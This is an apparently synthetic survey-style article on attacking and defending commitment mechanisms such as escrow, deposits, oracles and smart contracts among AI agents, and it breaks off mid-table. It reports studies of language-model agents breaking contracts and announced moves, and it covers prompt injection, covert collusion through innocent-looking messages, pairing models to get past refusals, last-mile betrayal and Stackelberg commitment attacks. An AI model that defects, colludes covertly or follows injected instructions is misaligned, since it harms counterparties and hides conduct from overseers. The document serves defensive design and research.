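# Attacks on the commitment mechanisms of multi-agent AI systems, and defences against them

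## What a commitment mechanism is and what it must guarantee

AI agents are programs, usually built on large language models, that act for a person or a company. They buy goods, hire other agents and send payments, and much of this work depends on promises between agents whose owners have never met. A commitment is a restriction on an agent's future actions that others can observe and rely on. A commitment mechanism is the contract, program, deposit, signature or institution that makes the restriction binding. An attacker who defeats the mechanism can break a promise or take the money that secured it.

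*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), which proposes a system for enforcing agreements between agents, starts from the observation that instructions, policies and deal terms are all text, which cannot make an agent comply. The agent may make a mistake, follow instructions on a malicious web page, or serve a company whose interests differ from the client's. Lawsuits are a weaker threat against agents than against people because the law does not generally recognise an agent as a person that must answer for a breach, although the people or companies behind it may be liable. Reputation is also a weaker deterrent. As *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) points out, anyone can start and stop agents at will, so an agent may have no lasting reputation to lose.

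### Why neither side wants to go first

Suppose a buyer's agent hires a seller's agent to deliver a dataset at a price of 100. The data is worth 150 to the buyer and costs the seller 60 to produce, so an honest trade leaves the buyer 50 better off and the seller 40. If the seller delivers first, the buyer can keep both the data and the money, gaining 150 while the seller loses 60. If the buyer pays first, the seller can keep the 100 and deliver nothing. *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, 2018) named the problem after the prisoner's dilemma, though here the players move in turn.

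Game theorists predict the outcome of such a game by looking for a subgame perfect equilibrium, which is a set of strategies in which no player gains by deviating at any point of the game. They find it by working backwards from the last move. Suppose the seller first chooses whether to deliver, and the buyer then chooses whether to pay. After delivery, the buyer gets 50 if it pays and 150 if it doesn't, so it keeps the money. The seller foresees this and stays out, because it would lose 60 by delivering and gets zero by staying out. No trade takes place, and a joint gain of 90 is lost. The buyer can announce beforehand that it will pay, but the announcement, like an empty threat, changes none of the payoffs and so doesn't affect the equilibrium.

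Language models told to maximise their own gain often behave much as this analysis predicts. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had models carry out supply contracts over eleven weeks of alternating payment and production, with nobody enforcing the terms. GPT-5.6 Sol, playing the customer, broke the contract in 90% of games against a supplier that kept its side for as long as the customer did, typically by withholding the final payment once all the goods had arrived. As suppliers, the three models tested broke between 16% and 42% of contracts. The rate stayed about the same when the contracts were easier to fulfil, so difficulty does not explain it. Telling the models not to defect, or that they would deal with the same partner again, reduced defection to between 2.8% and 13.1%. Such instructions help an owner who wants an honest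 agent, but they give the other party little assurance because it normally cannot see them.

Public announcements are no more dependable. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three models announce a move and then choose one in six different games. Claude Opus 4.6 never deviated from its announced move in one game but did so 61.9% of the time in another; Llama 4 Maverick's highest rate was 98.6%. Some deviations were harmless, as when Llama agents sharing a restaurant bill announced expensive orders and then chose cheap ones. But in mixed groups, some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as idle talk, which led to gaps in earnings that lasted all ten rounds. An earlier experiment, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), found that nine models departed from public promises in 56.6% of scenarios, though the experimenters had assigned those promises.

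### How escrow and deposits change the choice

Escrow is money that a third party or a program holds until agreed conditions are met. A deposit is money that a party forfeits if it is found to have broken the rules; taking it is usually called slashing. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari combine the two. The version below, in which each side deposits 30, follows the simplification by Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) in *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains*.

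The seller publishes a fingerprint of the correct file (a short code computed from its contents) and pays its deposit into the escrow program. The buyer pays in 130, which covers the price and its own deposit. The seller then delivers the file through the program, and the buyer either accepts or complains. If the buyer accepts, the program pays the seller and returns both deposits. If the buyer complains, the program computes the fingerprint of the delivered file and compares it with the published one. If they match, the complaint was false, so the seller gets the price and the buyer loses its deposit. If they differ, the seller cheated, so the buyer gets its money back and the seller loses its deposit.

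| Seller delivers | Buyer's reply | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct data | Accepts | 50 | 40 |
| Correct data | Complains | 20 | 40 |
| Wrong data | Complains | 0 | −30 |
| Wrong data | Accepts | −100 | 100 |

The table assumes that a wrong file costs the seller nothing to make. If we work backwards again, a buyer with correct data prefers 50 to 20 and accepts, while a buyer with wrong data prefers 0 to −100 and complains. The seller therefore compares 40 with −30 and delivers the real dataset. Honest trade is now the only subgame perfect equilibrium. Most of the seller's incentive comes from the price held in escrow, since even without any deposit it would choose 40 over zero. The buyer's deposit deters false complaints, which would otherwise cost the buyer nothing.

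Whether this works depends on the details. In the original design, a buyer who never replies locks up the price and both deposits permanently. If that buyer already has the data, they still end up 20 ahead, while the seller ends at −90. A selfish buyer would prefer to reply and end up with 50, but a spiteful one can give up 30 to cost the seller 130. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari acknowledge that their analysis does not cover parties who accept a loss in order to do harm. The original design also lets the seller deliver outside the program, and it destroys all the money if the buyer's evidence is unreadable. A buyer who receives garbage would then lose 130 by complaining but only 100 by accepting, an option their analysis omits. Routing the delivery through the program avoids this problem because the program then has the seller's own file to compare.

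A fingerprint also has to exist before the trade. A dataset that the seller has not yet collected has none, and no program can check by itself whether the rows are accurate. The contract then needs an oracle, which is a source of facts about the outside world, such as a price or whether work was delivered. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (Schwartzbach, 2020) uses an oracle only in a dispute. A buyer who complains stakes a wager, the seller may match it, and the oracle decides which side is honest. The winner receives the price and its own wager back, and the loser receives nothing.

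How good must the oracle be? Write γ for its error rate, x for the price and λ for the wager. A cheating seller who contests the complaint wins x with probability γ and loses λ otherwise, so contesting must have a negative expected value. An honest seller must find contesting worthwhile. Together these conditions give

x·γ/(1 − γ) < λ < x·(1 − γ)/γ,

which no wager can satisfy unless γ is below one half. In the example, a wager of 30 deters the cheating seller only if the oracle errs in fewer than about 23% of disputes. Raising the wager to 100 stretches the tolerance to anything under 50%.

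### Signatures, hashes and blockchains

Most of these mechanisms rely on a few tools from cryptography. A digital signature uses a secret key and a public key. Only someone with the secret key can produce the signature, anyone with the public key can check it, and changing a single character of the message makes the check fail. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly this text, but not that the agent understood it or that the agent's owner wanted the deal.

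The fingerprint in the escrow is the output of a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code. In a hash commitment, the owner of a hidden value publishes its code now and can reveal the value later, so that others can check that the two match. The commitment must be binding, meaning that the owner cannot later reveal a different value that fits the code, and hiding, meaning that nobody can work out the value from the code. Hiding fails easily when there are few possible values. If the buyer publishes the hash of its highest acceptable price, and everyone knows that this is a whole number up to 200, the seller can hash all the candidates and see which one matches. To prevent this, the buyer can hash the price together with a long random string and reveal both at the end. The owner of a value can still refuse to reveal it, which is one reason designers add deposits.

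A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep in blocks linked by hashes, so that no single operator can change past entries unnoticed. The participants who assemble each block can still choose which transactions it includes. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that runs as written, outside its author's control once deployed, and holds funds deposited before the other party acts. Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2026), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, attribute its strength as a commitment to the fact that nobody can change the code after deployment, which makes the commitment as strong as the security of the underlying network.

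### What makes each mechanism binding

An escrow binds because the paying party no longer controls the money. A deposit leaves the party free to cheat but makes cheating expensive, so it works only while the expected loss exceeds the gain. A deposit of 30 would not stop a seller who could resell the buyer's secrets for 1,000. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction more generally. Some mechanisms prove cryptographically that a party followed the rules, while others watch for violations and punish them. Punishment is inadequate where a rare violation brings a very large gain. The paper found that deployed systems mostly relied on punishment because proofs took a lot of computation: proving that a small neural network had run correctly multiplied its running time by ten to twenty.

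A mandate is a signed record of what a user allows an agent to buy or pay. It binds the agent when whoever moves the money checks the signature and refuses any transaction outside the limits. A published program lets the other side read in advance how an agent will act. It binds the agent only if the agent actually runs that program, which trusted hardware or some other form of proof has to show.

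An intermediary relays, orders or executes other agents' commitments; game theorists often call it a mediator. For example, a marketplace that holds the buyer's payment binds both sides by controlling the money. The marketplace itself is restrained mostly by its reputation and the law. Schwartzbach gives the counterexample of darknet markets, where hackers or the operators themselves stole the money held in escrow.

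Contracts in ordinary language can also bind agents if someone has the power to apply them. Wyse and colleagues tested both forms in a board game in which agents promised to pay for each other's moves. In one version, a program made the agreed transfers automatically. In another, a separate language model reread the whole negotiation at every turn and ruled on whether a move fell under the deal. The second form can cover terms that are hard to write as code, but it requires trusting the model that judges the deal instead of the code.

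### Where the idea comes from

The economist Thomas Schelling showed that limiting one's own options can be a strategic advantage. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) begins its short history of commitment devices with this result and adds the usual condition that others must believe the limit will hold. A related line of work runs from John von Neumann through Nigel Howard's "metagames" of 1971 to Moshe Tennenholtz, who in 2004 described players that submit programs that can read each other's source code before acting. Two such programs can cooperate in a single encounter where ordinary players would not, because each can make its cooperation depend on the other's code.

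Computer scientists working on software agents first used "commitment" to mean an agent's persistence in its own intentions. Later, as *Empty Commitments* (2026) recounts, Munindar Singh and others redefined it as a relation between agents, one with a formal life cycle. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) applied contracts to agents that learn by trial and error. It proved that if every agent can see the full state of the game and the range of possible contracts is rich enough, every subgame perfect equilibrium is socially optimal.

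Language models can achieve much of the cooperation that commitment mechanisms make possible. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran six models through four social dilemmas and measured how much of the available gain from cooperation they captured. The models captured 7% without any mechanism, 80% with contracts that shifted payoffs according to what each player did, and about 70% when they could delegate the decision to a mediator. Repeated play with the same partner gave 59%, and reputation among changing partners only 23% to 32%. In theory, every mechanism except the simplest reputation system could have supported full cooperation as a subgame perfect equilibrium. However, both the theorem and the experiment assume that the payments in the contract always happen. Outside the laboratory, each stage of a commitment has to work for enforcement to be certain, and each stage can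 fail.

### The life of a commitment

The commitment begins when the two agents agree on terms: what the dataset must contain, the price, the deadline, the deposits and who settles disputes. Both agents must have the same terms, and those terms must match what the owners meant, since enforcement cannot correct a wrong agreement. The agent must also be able to keep its promise. *Empty Commitments* covers replies in which a model promises something that its deployment gives it no means to do.

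Next, each agent signs. The signature must come from an agent with authority to make this deal, and it must cover these terms and this one purchase, so that nobody can reuse it for another. An intermediary then carries the signed message to the escrow or the blockchain. The message has to arrive unaltered and before the deadline, and the intermediary should not be able to profit from reading it first.

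While the seller's agent works, the buyer needs assurance that the agent stays within the agreed limits. Ciliberto and colleagues check this before every action. In their example, a travel agency's agent books a family's trip on a budget of 2,000 euros and may send the passport only to the consulate. Each request must carry a mathematical proof that it respects these limits, and a program runs the request only if the proof is correct. An agent deceived by a fraudulent email cannot send the passport elsewhere, because it cannot supply a valid proof for that request. The guarantee depends on an accurate description of what the tools do.

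Once the data arrives, someone must report truthfully and promptly whether it meets the terms, and neither party should control that report. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes an arrangement that treats the work as successful unless the client objects within a set period and posts a bond equal to the worker's. If automatic checks cannot settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides, and the contract releases or slashes the stake accordingly.

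The mechanism must then pay the right party the right amount exactly once, and the losing side must not be able to block the payment. In the travel contract, the agency receives its 300 euros as soon as its agent proves that the hotels are confirmed and the visa has been granted, whether or not the family approves.

Finally, the commitment has to end even if one side has disappeared. The travel contract refunds the escrow after thirty days or if the consulate refuses the visa. Under Schwartzbach's time limits, a buyer who does not respond is treated as having received the goods, and a seller who ignores a complaint is treated as not having delivered. In the dataset example, the seller would receive its 100 under this rule, whereas the original two-deposit design leaves the money locked forever. Any permission the agents signed should expire when the commitment ends, because otherwise an old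 signature could still authorise a new payment.

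## Listing who can attack a commitment and what they gain

A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, what each attacker can do, and what the defender wants to protect. Designers of commitment mechanisms also need one to choose the size of a deposit, because that choice requires an estimate of what an attacker would gain by cheating.

*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, lists what an account of an attacker must include, namely the attacker's position, what they can do from it, how long their influence lasts, and which property of which party needs protection. Position alone is not enough, since two attackers who each run a participating agent may differ in whether they can alter messages or shared records. In the dataset trade, the entry for the seller might read as follows. The seller knows the contract and whatever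 the buyer's agent tells it. It can send any file and any message until the deadline. It cannot read the buyer's private instructions, forge a signature or influence the oracle. The property to protect is that the buyer pays 100 only for the dataset in the contract.

A description of an attacker should cover what the attacker cannot do as carefully as what it can. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026), which tests agents' communication protocols, gives its attacker one legitimate agent with ordinary privileges and no access to other agents' credentials or hidden prompts. It rules out stolen credentials, compromised servers and collusion. Because these limits are explicit, readers can see that a system that passes the test might still fail against two sellers working together.

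### Who can attack, and from where

The counterparty sees the terms and its side of the negotiation, controls its own performance, and can stall until each deadline. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, lists three things a counterparty might do: manipulate the negotiation, deny having agreed, or exploit the timing of the escrow. The protocol requires both sides to sign the same document before any money enters the escrow, which prevents a counterparty from later denying the agreement but not from manipulating the negotiation.

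An intermediary sees messages before they take effect and can delay, drop or reorder them, though it cannot forge a signature. It can also act on what it reads, for instance by placing its own order ahead of a customer's (front-running). An attacker with read-only access can profit too. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) includes among its attackers anyone who can read network traffic or server logs, such as the staff of a monitoring service. If they learned that the data is worth 150 to the buyer, they could sell that information to the seller, who would then hold out for more than 100.

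The oracle's operator decides which facts the contract acts on, and can report falsely, late or not at all. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of security in agent commerce, describes four ways to corrupt an evaluator, an agent that judges the work before the escrow pays. A dishonest seller can bribe the evaluator, secretly own it, fill the pool of candidates with its own evaluators, or insert one by getting a transaction processed before the selection. There is little evidence that anyone has done this. The two works the review cites as direct support for collusion against escrows both describe escrow protocols, and the review marks the category as more speculative than most.

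An outsider with no account, deposit or view of the deal can still write web pages, product reviews, tool descriptions or token names on a blockchain. An agent that reads this text may follow instructions hidden in it, which is called prompt injection. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for Australia's industry department, cites an assessment that found 506 prompt injection attempts in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

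The company that runs an agent usually has the most access, since it can read everything the agent reads, rewrite its instructions or switch it off. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists two threats from the company: running an altered model in place of the original, and denying responsibility for what the agent did. The victim may be the company's own customer. In the travel example of Ciliberto and colleagues, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, and the system refuses because the hotel has no qualifying rating on record. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds insiders with elevated authority, so the list should also cover dishonest employees.

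Any of these attackers may also work in a group, and the group may be one person with many identities, which is known as a Sybil attack. *AgentValve* (2026), a design for authorising payments in open markets, assumes that an attacker can create unlimited identities and have them all vouch for one another, but is limited by how much honest agents trust those identities. The assumption is realistic. Reid and colleagues report that researchers could link more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook to only about 17,000 people. Extra identities can also break guarantees that depend on the share of members who are malicious. Some voting systems, for example, are safe only while that share is below a third. An attacker with one seat out of seven can break this guarantee by adding two identities, which gives them three seats out of nine. Yang and colleagues therefore call such claims incomplete unless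 the system also controls who may join.

An attack often starts at one step and does its damage at another. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) makes this point about single transactions, where false data at the observation stage corrupts the plan that follows. The table applies this to the life of a commitment and lists the attackers best placed to attack at each step.

| Step | Attackers | Example in the dataset trade |
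|---|---|---|
| Agreeing terms | Counterparty, outsider | Hidden text on a web page leads the buyer's agent to offer 140 |
| Signing | Company that runs the agent | The seller's company later denies that its agent had authority |
| Carrying messages | Intermediary | The marketplace holds back the buyer's complaint until the deadline has passed |
| Doing the work | Company that runs the agent, outsider | The seller's company switches to a cheaper model that invents rows |
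| Reporting the result | Oracle operator, colluding group | The seller secretly owns the evaluator that approves the file |
| Paying | Counterparty, intermediary | The seller submits one signed payment twice |
| Ending | Counterparty, intermediary | The buyer never replies, and the money stays locked |

### Breaking a commitment and exploiting one

An attack breaks a commitment if the promised action does not happen. For example, the seller takes payment and sends nothing, or the company running the buyer's agent withdraws money it had promised to leave in escrow. An attack exploits a commitment if the mechanism does exactly what its terms require and someone suffers for it. For example, if the contract pays the seller when no complaint arrives in time, the marketplace can trigger the payment by holding back a complaint.

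A single fraud can both break a promise and exploit a commitment mechanism. A seller who delivers garbage and bribes the evaluator has broken the promise to deliver and exploited the escrow, which paid out as designed on a false report. Sun and colleagues describe this second kind of failure as a problem with the inputs to a commitment rather than its credibility.

Larger deposits and stricter enforcement help against broken commitments, but they make an exploit more certain to succeed, because the victim can no longer back out. Reid and colleagues give an example in which nobody intends harm. A company authorises its purchasing agent to spend 20,000 dollars on servers, notices during the negotiation that it meant 10,000, and lowers the limit. The agent, which checked its authority only at the start, closes the deal above the new limit. The supplier holds a commitment in proper form and may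 already be shipping goods. Even with a stronger contract, the company would have suffered this loss unless the agent had checked its authority again just before signing.

### When an attack pays

For an attacker who wants money, the basic test is whether

pG − (1 − p)L − C > 0,

where p is the chance of success, G the gain, L the deposit lost on failure and C the cost of the attack. Suppose a cheating seller has a 40% chance of collecting the price of 100, risks the usual deposit of 30 and spends 5 on the attempt. The expected profit is 40 − 18 − 5 = 17. Raising the deposit to 70 turns this into a loss of 7, and the break-even point lies at about 58.

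The formula assumes that every failed attempt costs the attacker the deposit. If only half of the failures are detected, the deposit of 70 no longer deters the attack, since the expected profit is 40 − 21 − 5 = 14. Many attackers have no deposit to lose. For an outsider, or an oracle operator who has posted nothing, L is zero and the same attack has an expected profit of 35. The seller's deposit does not directly restrain either of them, so each attacker on the list needs its own calculation.

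Reusing an attack lowers its cost per contract. An attack that costs 500 to develop would lose 478 on average against a single dataset contract with a deposit of 30. If the attacker uses it against a hundred contracts with the same terms, the development cost falls to 5 per contract and the expected profit returns to 17 per contract. AI systems that find contract flaws lower the cost further. A cautious designer therefore sets C to zero, which in this example raises the necessary deposit from 58 to about 67.

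Even that can be too little if all the contracts share one piece of code, because the attacker can learn from the first attempt. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the code has a usable flaw, and each theft gains 100. The attacker tries one contract, gives up if the attempt fails, and otherwise repeats it on nine more, so they risk the deposit only once for a possible gain of 1,000. With a deposit of 70 and a total cost of 5, the expected profit is 400 − 42 − 5 = 353. Limiting the total money behind one piece of code, or halting all the contracts after the first theft, works better here than raising each deposit.

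Sun and colleagues cite a real case in which the gain was too large for penalties to deter. In April 2023, someone exploited a blockchain's commitment system and caused losses of $20 million. If a theft of that size had a 40% chance of success, deterring it would take a deposit of more than $13 million.

The profit test misses attackers who want only to do harm. The spiteful buyer in the original two-deposit escrow gives up 30 to make the seller lose 130. A more useful measure for this case is the damage per unit the attacker spends, here a little over four. Some attackers who seem spiteful profit elsewhere, as when a rival seller pays to ruin a competitor's delivery record, and the reviewer should add that profit to G. When the attacker wants only to do harm, the design has to limit the damage itself, as Schwartzbach's time limits do for a silent buyer.

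### Cooperation that assumes an honest mediator

Much research on cooperation between AI agents assumes that a trusted party will enforce their deals or coordinate their moves. Sun and colleagues argued in 2023 that this party has its own interests, and that the consequences of it acting on them can already be seen in blockchains.

Their clearest example is a game between two drivers at a crossing. A mediator draws one of four signals at random and tells each driver to go fast, go carefully or stop. A driver gets 7 for going fast while the other stops, 6 for going carefully while the other stops, and 2 for stopping while the other goes. Each driver is told "fast" a third of the time, "stop" half the time and "careful" a sixth of the time, so each averages 4.33 a round. If one driver bribes the mediator to tell them "fast" every time, that driver gets 7 a round and the other gets 2. The briber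 therefore profits from any bribe of less than 2.67 a round.

The numbers are correct, and the problem is worse than it first appears because the cheated driver still does best by obeying. Stopping in front of a fast car yields 2, going carefully yields 1 and going fast yields 0. The suggestion that the victim cannot prove the fraud is weaker. It holds for a single round, but an honest mediator would send the same signal ten times in a row only about once in 59,000 attempts, so a corrupt mediator in a long relationship has to cheat sparingly.

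The paper's other examples vary in strength. Blockchain operators do profit from seeing other people's transactions first, and the paper puts these profits in the millions to billions of dollars. The auctioneer example is equally strong. In an auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, an auctioneer who sees bids of 100 and 60 can invent a bid of 99 and collect 39 more. A weaker example comes from experiments in which an agent learned to propose contracts that gave it nearly all the gains from cooperation. Such contracts are unfair, but they still leave the other side slightly better off than with no deal.

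The claim that a mediator would take bribes to vouch for a false description of an agent's program is more speculative. It depends on the other agents being unable to check the program themselves, and the paper reports no case of it. The paper also does not test the prediction that agents would jam communications so that a mediator sees only their own commitments.

### What later frameworks add

Sun and colleagues concentrated on the mediator, while Schroeder de Witt's *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) looked at what groups of agents can do together. Agents could collude through messages that look innocent. For example, a seller and an evaluator could agree on a bribe through the wording of a routine status report. Rewriting every message might destroy the hidden signal, but in a trial with agents that built small computer games, it cut the number of full successes from 15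 to 4 and some hidden channels survived. Combining models is another threat. A capable model that refused harmful requests and a weaker one without such limits together produced vulnerable code in 43% of attempts, against less than 3% for either alone. Stating in a threat model that the seller's agent uses a safe model therefore rules out few attacks. Schroeder de Witt also doubted the remedy that Sun and colleagues favoured, noting that smart contracts and cryptographic proofs did not yet scale to the largest models.

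Reid and colleagues organise the problem by who has the power to respond. If one organisation runs every agent, it can change or stop any of them. If several organisations share a marketplace, its rules can require verified identities, common definitions of words such as "delivery", and binding commitments through smart contracts. Nobody can impose such rules on the open internet, where Reid and colleagues advise treating every counterparty as hostile. Agents are poor at telling allies from enemies. In one hidden-role game cited in the framework, the deceiving side won 70% of the time, although the two sides are roughly even when competent people play.

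The framework also includes attacks that unfold over many contracts. In last-mile betrayal, an agent behaves honestly until the stakes are high and then defects. Suppose a seller delivers twenty datasets properly and then wins an order for 5,000, with the deposit still at 30. The attack described above would then bring the seller an expected profit of 1,977. The deposit therefore has to grow with the order, whatever the seller's record. Over time, successful agents could also gain influence over the reputation systems and registries that others use to judge them. The framework presents this mostly as a projection, because nobody has yet observed it at scale.

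Yang and colleagues point to a gap in the evidence behind all such lists of attackers, because many experiments fix the members, message routes and permissions for the whole run, whereas working systems change them constantly. If the seller's agent hires a helper halfway through the job and passes on its access, the buyer faces a possible attacker that was not in the system when the two sides signed.

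## Checking whether agents can exploit an agreement by committing first

So far, each agent in the escrow has had only the moves that the contract offers. But an agent with access to a blockchain can also deploy a second contract that controls the agent's later moves and makes them depend on what the other agent has promised. For example, a seller could bind itself to deliver a worthless file unless the buyer first agrees to an extra condition. This breaks none of the escrow's rules and requires no flaw in its code, but honest trade may no longer be the equilibrium.

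Landis and Schwartzbach call the second contract a side contract. They compare the problem to attacks that recover a secret key by timing the circuit that uses it. In both cases, the designers proved the system secure in a simpler setting than the one where it runs.

### Commitments as cuts in a game tree

*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) introduced the model behind this work, which represents a game as a tree. Each branching point belongs to one player, who chooses a branch, and each end point lists what every player receives. A contract that acts for a player affects the others only by ruling out some of that player's moves, so the model treats it as a cut that removes those branches. A cut must leave the player at least one move at every point where the player has to choose. If the player cannot tell two situations apart, the cut must remove the same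 moves in both.

Choosing a cut then becomes a move in a larger game. The tree gets a new branching point at the top, with one branch for each possible cut. Each branch leads to a copy of the original game without the moves that the cut removes. If several players can commit, the tree gets one such layer for each player. The player in the top layer can choose a different cut for every commitment that the players below might make. Commitments of this kind are absolute, meaning that they are irrevocable and can depend on what other players commit to.

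With a single commitment, the model reproduces the Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits before a follower. With two commitments, it reproduces the reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader announces a response to everything the follower might do. Committing first is never a disadvantage, because the leader can always deploy an empty contract.

*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) illustrates the effect with a coin and a bomb. In a slightly simplified version, player 2 has a coin worth 1 and can keep it or hand it to player 1. If player 2 keeps it, player 1 can do nothing or set off a bomb that leaves each of them with −100. Without commitments the bomb is an empty threat, so player 2 keeps the coin. If player 1 can commit first, it can remove one of its own two options or leave both open. If it removes nothing or removes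 the bomb, player 2 still keeps the coin. If it removes the option of doing nothing, player 2 must choose between 0 and −100, and hands the coin over. Player 1 therefore commits to setting off the bomb if player 2 keeps the coin, and gets the coin without having to use the bomb.

A Stackelberg attack uses an absolute commitment to shift a game's outcome in the attacker's favour or to another player's harm. A game is Stackelberg resilient if its equilibrium outcomes stay the same when players can make absolute commitments, in any order. It is k-resilient if this holds when any k of the players can commit. The coin game is not even 1-resilient.

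The order in which agents commit matters because an agent that commits first can deter another agent's threat. In *Smart Contract Commitment Attacks*, an online essay, Landis and Schwartzbach give an example with two politicians, Boris and Alice. Boris programs a doomsday machine to go off unless Alice gives him her lunch, and she gives it up. The next day, Alice commits first, with a program that keeps her lunch locked away if Boris gives his machine the same order. Giving that order would now set off the machine and destroy everyone, including Boris, so he doesn't give it.

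### Finding every outcome that a threat can produce

For two players who can see all earlier moves, Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give an efficient way to find what the first to commit can achieve. Call that player the attacker and the other the target. The algorithm computes the inducible region, which is the set of end points that the attacker can bring about with some commitment. It relies on one operation:

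threaten(A, B) = all outcomes x in A for which some outcome y in B gives the target less than x does.

In other words, the attacker can push the target into x if it has something worse to hold over it. The algorithm starts at the end points and works upwards:

1. At an end point, the region contains just that outcome.
2. Where the target moves, an outcome on one branch stays in the region only if the other branch contains an inducible outcome that is worse for the target. Otherwise the target would take the other branch.
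3. Where the attacker moves, it can steer into either branch, so it keeps the regions of both. It can also demand any other outcome further down, provided that it has a worse inducible outcome to use as punishment. This includes outcomes that the target would never choose freely, because the target can commit to them in order to escape the punishment.
4. At the top, the attacker picks the outcome it likes best from the region.

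In the coin game, player 1 chooses between the bomb and doing nothing, so both outcomes enter the inducible region. One level up, player 2 chooses between that branch and handing over the coin. Handing it over is inducible because player 2 gets 0, which beats the −100 from the bomb, and keeping it in peace is inducible because 1 beats 0. The bomb leaves the region because player 2 can always avoid it by handing over the coin. Player 1 then picks the outcome in which it gets the coin.

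To test a two-party contract, a reviewer runs the algorithm twice, once with each party as the attacker. The contract is resilient if both runs end at the original equilibrium. The running time grows with the number of points in the tree times the number of end points, so it is negligible for an escrow with four or six outcomes.

### One threat against two escrows

Landis and Schwartzbach applied this test to the two escrow designs introduced earlier. In the design that checks a fingerprint, both outcomes were calculated with deposits of 30. A buyer who receives correct data gets 50 by accepting it and 20 by complaining, and a buyer who rejects a wrong file gets 0.

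If the seller commits first and the buyer second, the seller can use a contract that delivers a wrong file unless the buyer has committed to dispute a correct one. The buyer ends with 0 if it refuses and 20 if it complies, so it complies. It then receives the real dataset, disputes it as promised and loses its deposit, so honest trade is no longer the equilibrium.

The seller gains nothing from this, because the escrow destroys the forfeited deposit and the seller receives 40 whether the buyer accepts or complains. The proof therefore assumes that players are "weakly malicious", meaning that they prefer to hurt others when their own payoff is unaffected. This assumption limits the result, though a competitor's agent, or a seller with a small side bet on the buyer's failure, would fit it. If the escrow paid forfeited deposits to the injured party, every seller would have a reason to attack.

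A larger deposit can block this version of the threat. The buyer obeys only while 150 − 100 − deposit is above zero, so any deposit over 50 makes refusing better. However, the seller can instead threaten to send an unreadable file. In the original design by Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, complaining about such a file destroys all the money in the escrow. Obeying then leaves the buyer 150 better off than complaining, whatever the deposit, and Landis and Schwartzbach conclude that the threat always works. But a buyer who accepts the unreadable file loses only the price, so a deposit above 150 stops the attack.

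The attack also needs a commitment from both the seller and the buyer. If only the seller can commit, the buyer will still accept a correct file it receives, whatever the seller has committed to. The buyer's owner can therefore prevent the forced dispute by not letting its agent sign anything that commits it in advance to a response to a delivery.

The second escrow, designed by Schwartzbach, calls an oracle when the seller contests a complaint. The table gives the expected gains when each side wagers 100 and the oracle errs in 10% of disputes.

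| Seller | Buyer | Seller's answer | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers | Accepts | – | 50 | 40 |
| Delivers | Complains | Contests | −165 | 20 |
| Delivers | Complains | Gives in | 150 | −60 |
| Sends nothing | Complains | Contests | −20 | −80 |
| Sends nothing | Complains | Gives in | 0 | 0 |
| Sends nothing | Accepts | – | −100 | 100 |

The seller's worst credible threat is to send nothing and contest the buyer's complaint, which would cost the buyer 20 on average. Agreeing to the false dispute that the seller would demand would cost the buyer 165, so the buyer refuses. The seller also has no reason to demand it, since the dispute would cut the seller's gain from 40 to 20. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that this escrow is fully resilient.

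The figure of −165 assumes that a buyer who loses the dispute gets no value from the goods. This suits an undelivered parcel better than a dataset, which the buyer can use whatever the oracle decides. With the data's value counted in full, the false dispute costs the buyer 150 − 0.9 × 200 = −30. This is still worse than −20, but the margin has shrunk from 145 to 10. With a wager of only 30, which is still large enough to deter ordinary cheating, the comparison reverses. Obeying gives the buyer 33 and refusing gives −13. A spiteful seller could then give up 13 to cost the buyer 17. For data the buyer keeps, the threat fails only if

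value of the data < (price + wager) × (1 − 2 × error rate),

which in this example requires a wager above 87.5.

Both results cover only the moves included in the tree. If the agents can also commit to payments outside the escrow, the seller can threaten not to deliver unless it receives one. In the first escrow, a buyer that refuses ends up with 0, so the seller can demand nearly 50, effectively raising the agreed price from 100 to nearly 150. In the second, a buyer that refuses after its money is locked in ends up with −20, so the seller can demand nearly 70. The second escrow resists forced disputes but is more vulnerable to this kind of extortion. A reviewer should add side payments to the tree before running the algorithm.

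### Turning a fee auction into a lottery

Commitments can also let a group of agents exploit whoever runs the market. Blockchains auction the limited space in each block. Users attach tips to their transactions, and the block producer, who assembles the block, includes the transactions with the highest tips. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) shows how a single bidder can reduce the tips to almost nothing.

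Suppose a block has two places and three agents each want one. A place is worth 8 to the first agent, 10 to the second and 12 to the third, and all three know these values. In practice, agents can estimate them from recent tips. Normally the second and third agents each bid slightly more than 8 to outbid the first, so the block producer collects about 16.

Now the third agent commits first. It commits to bidding two tiny units of currency if both other agents commit to bidding one unit, and otherwise to making its normal bid of just over 8. If they comply, the third agent is sure of a place and the other two have equal chances of getting the remaining place.

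| | Normal auction | After the attack |
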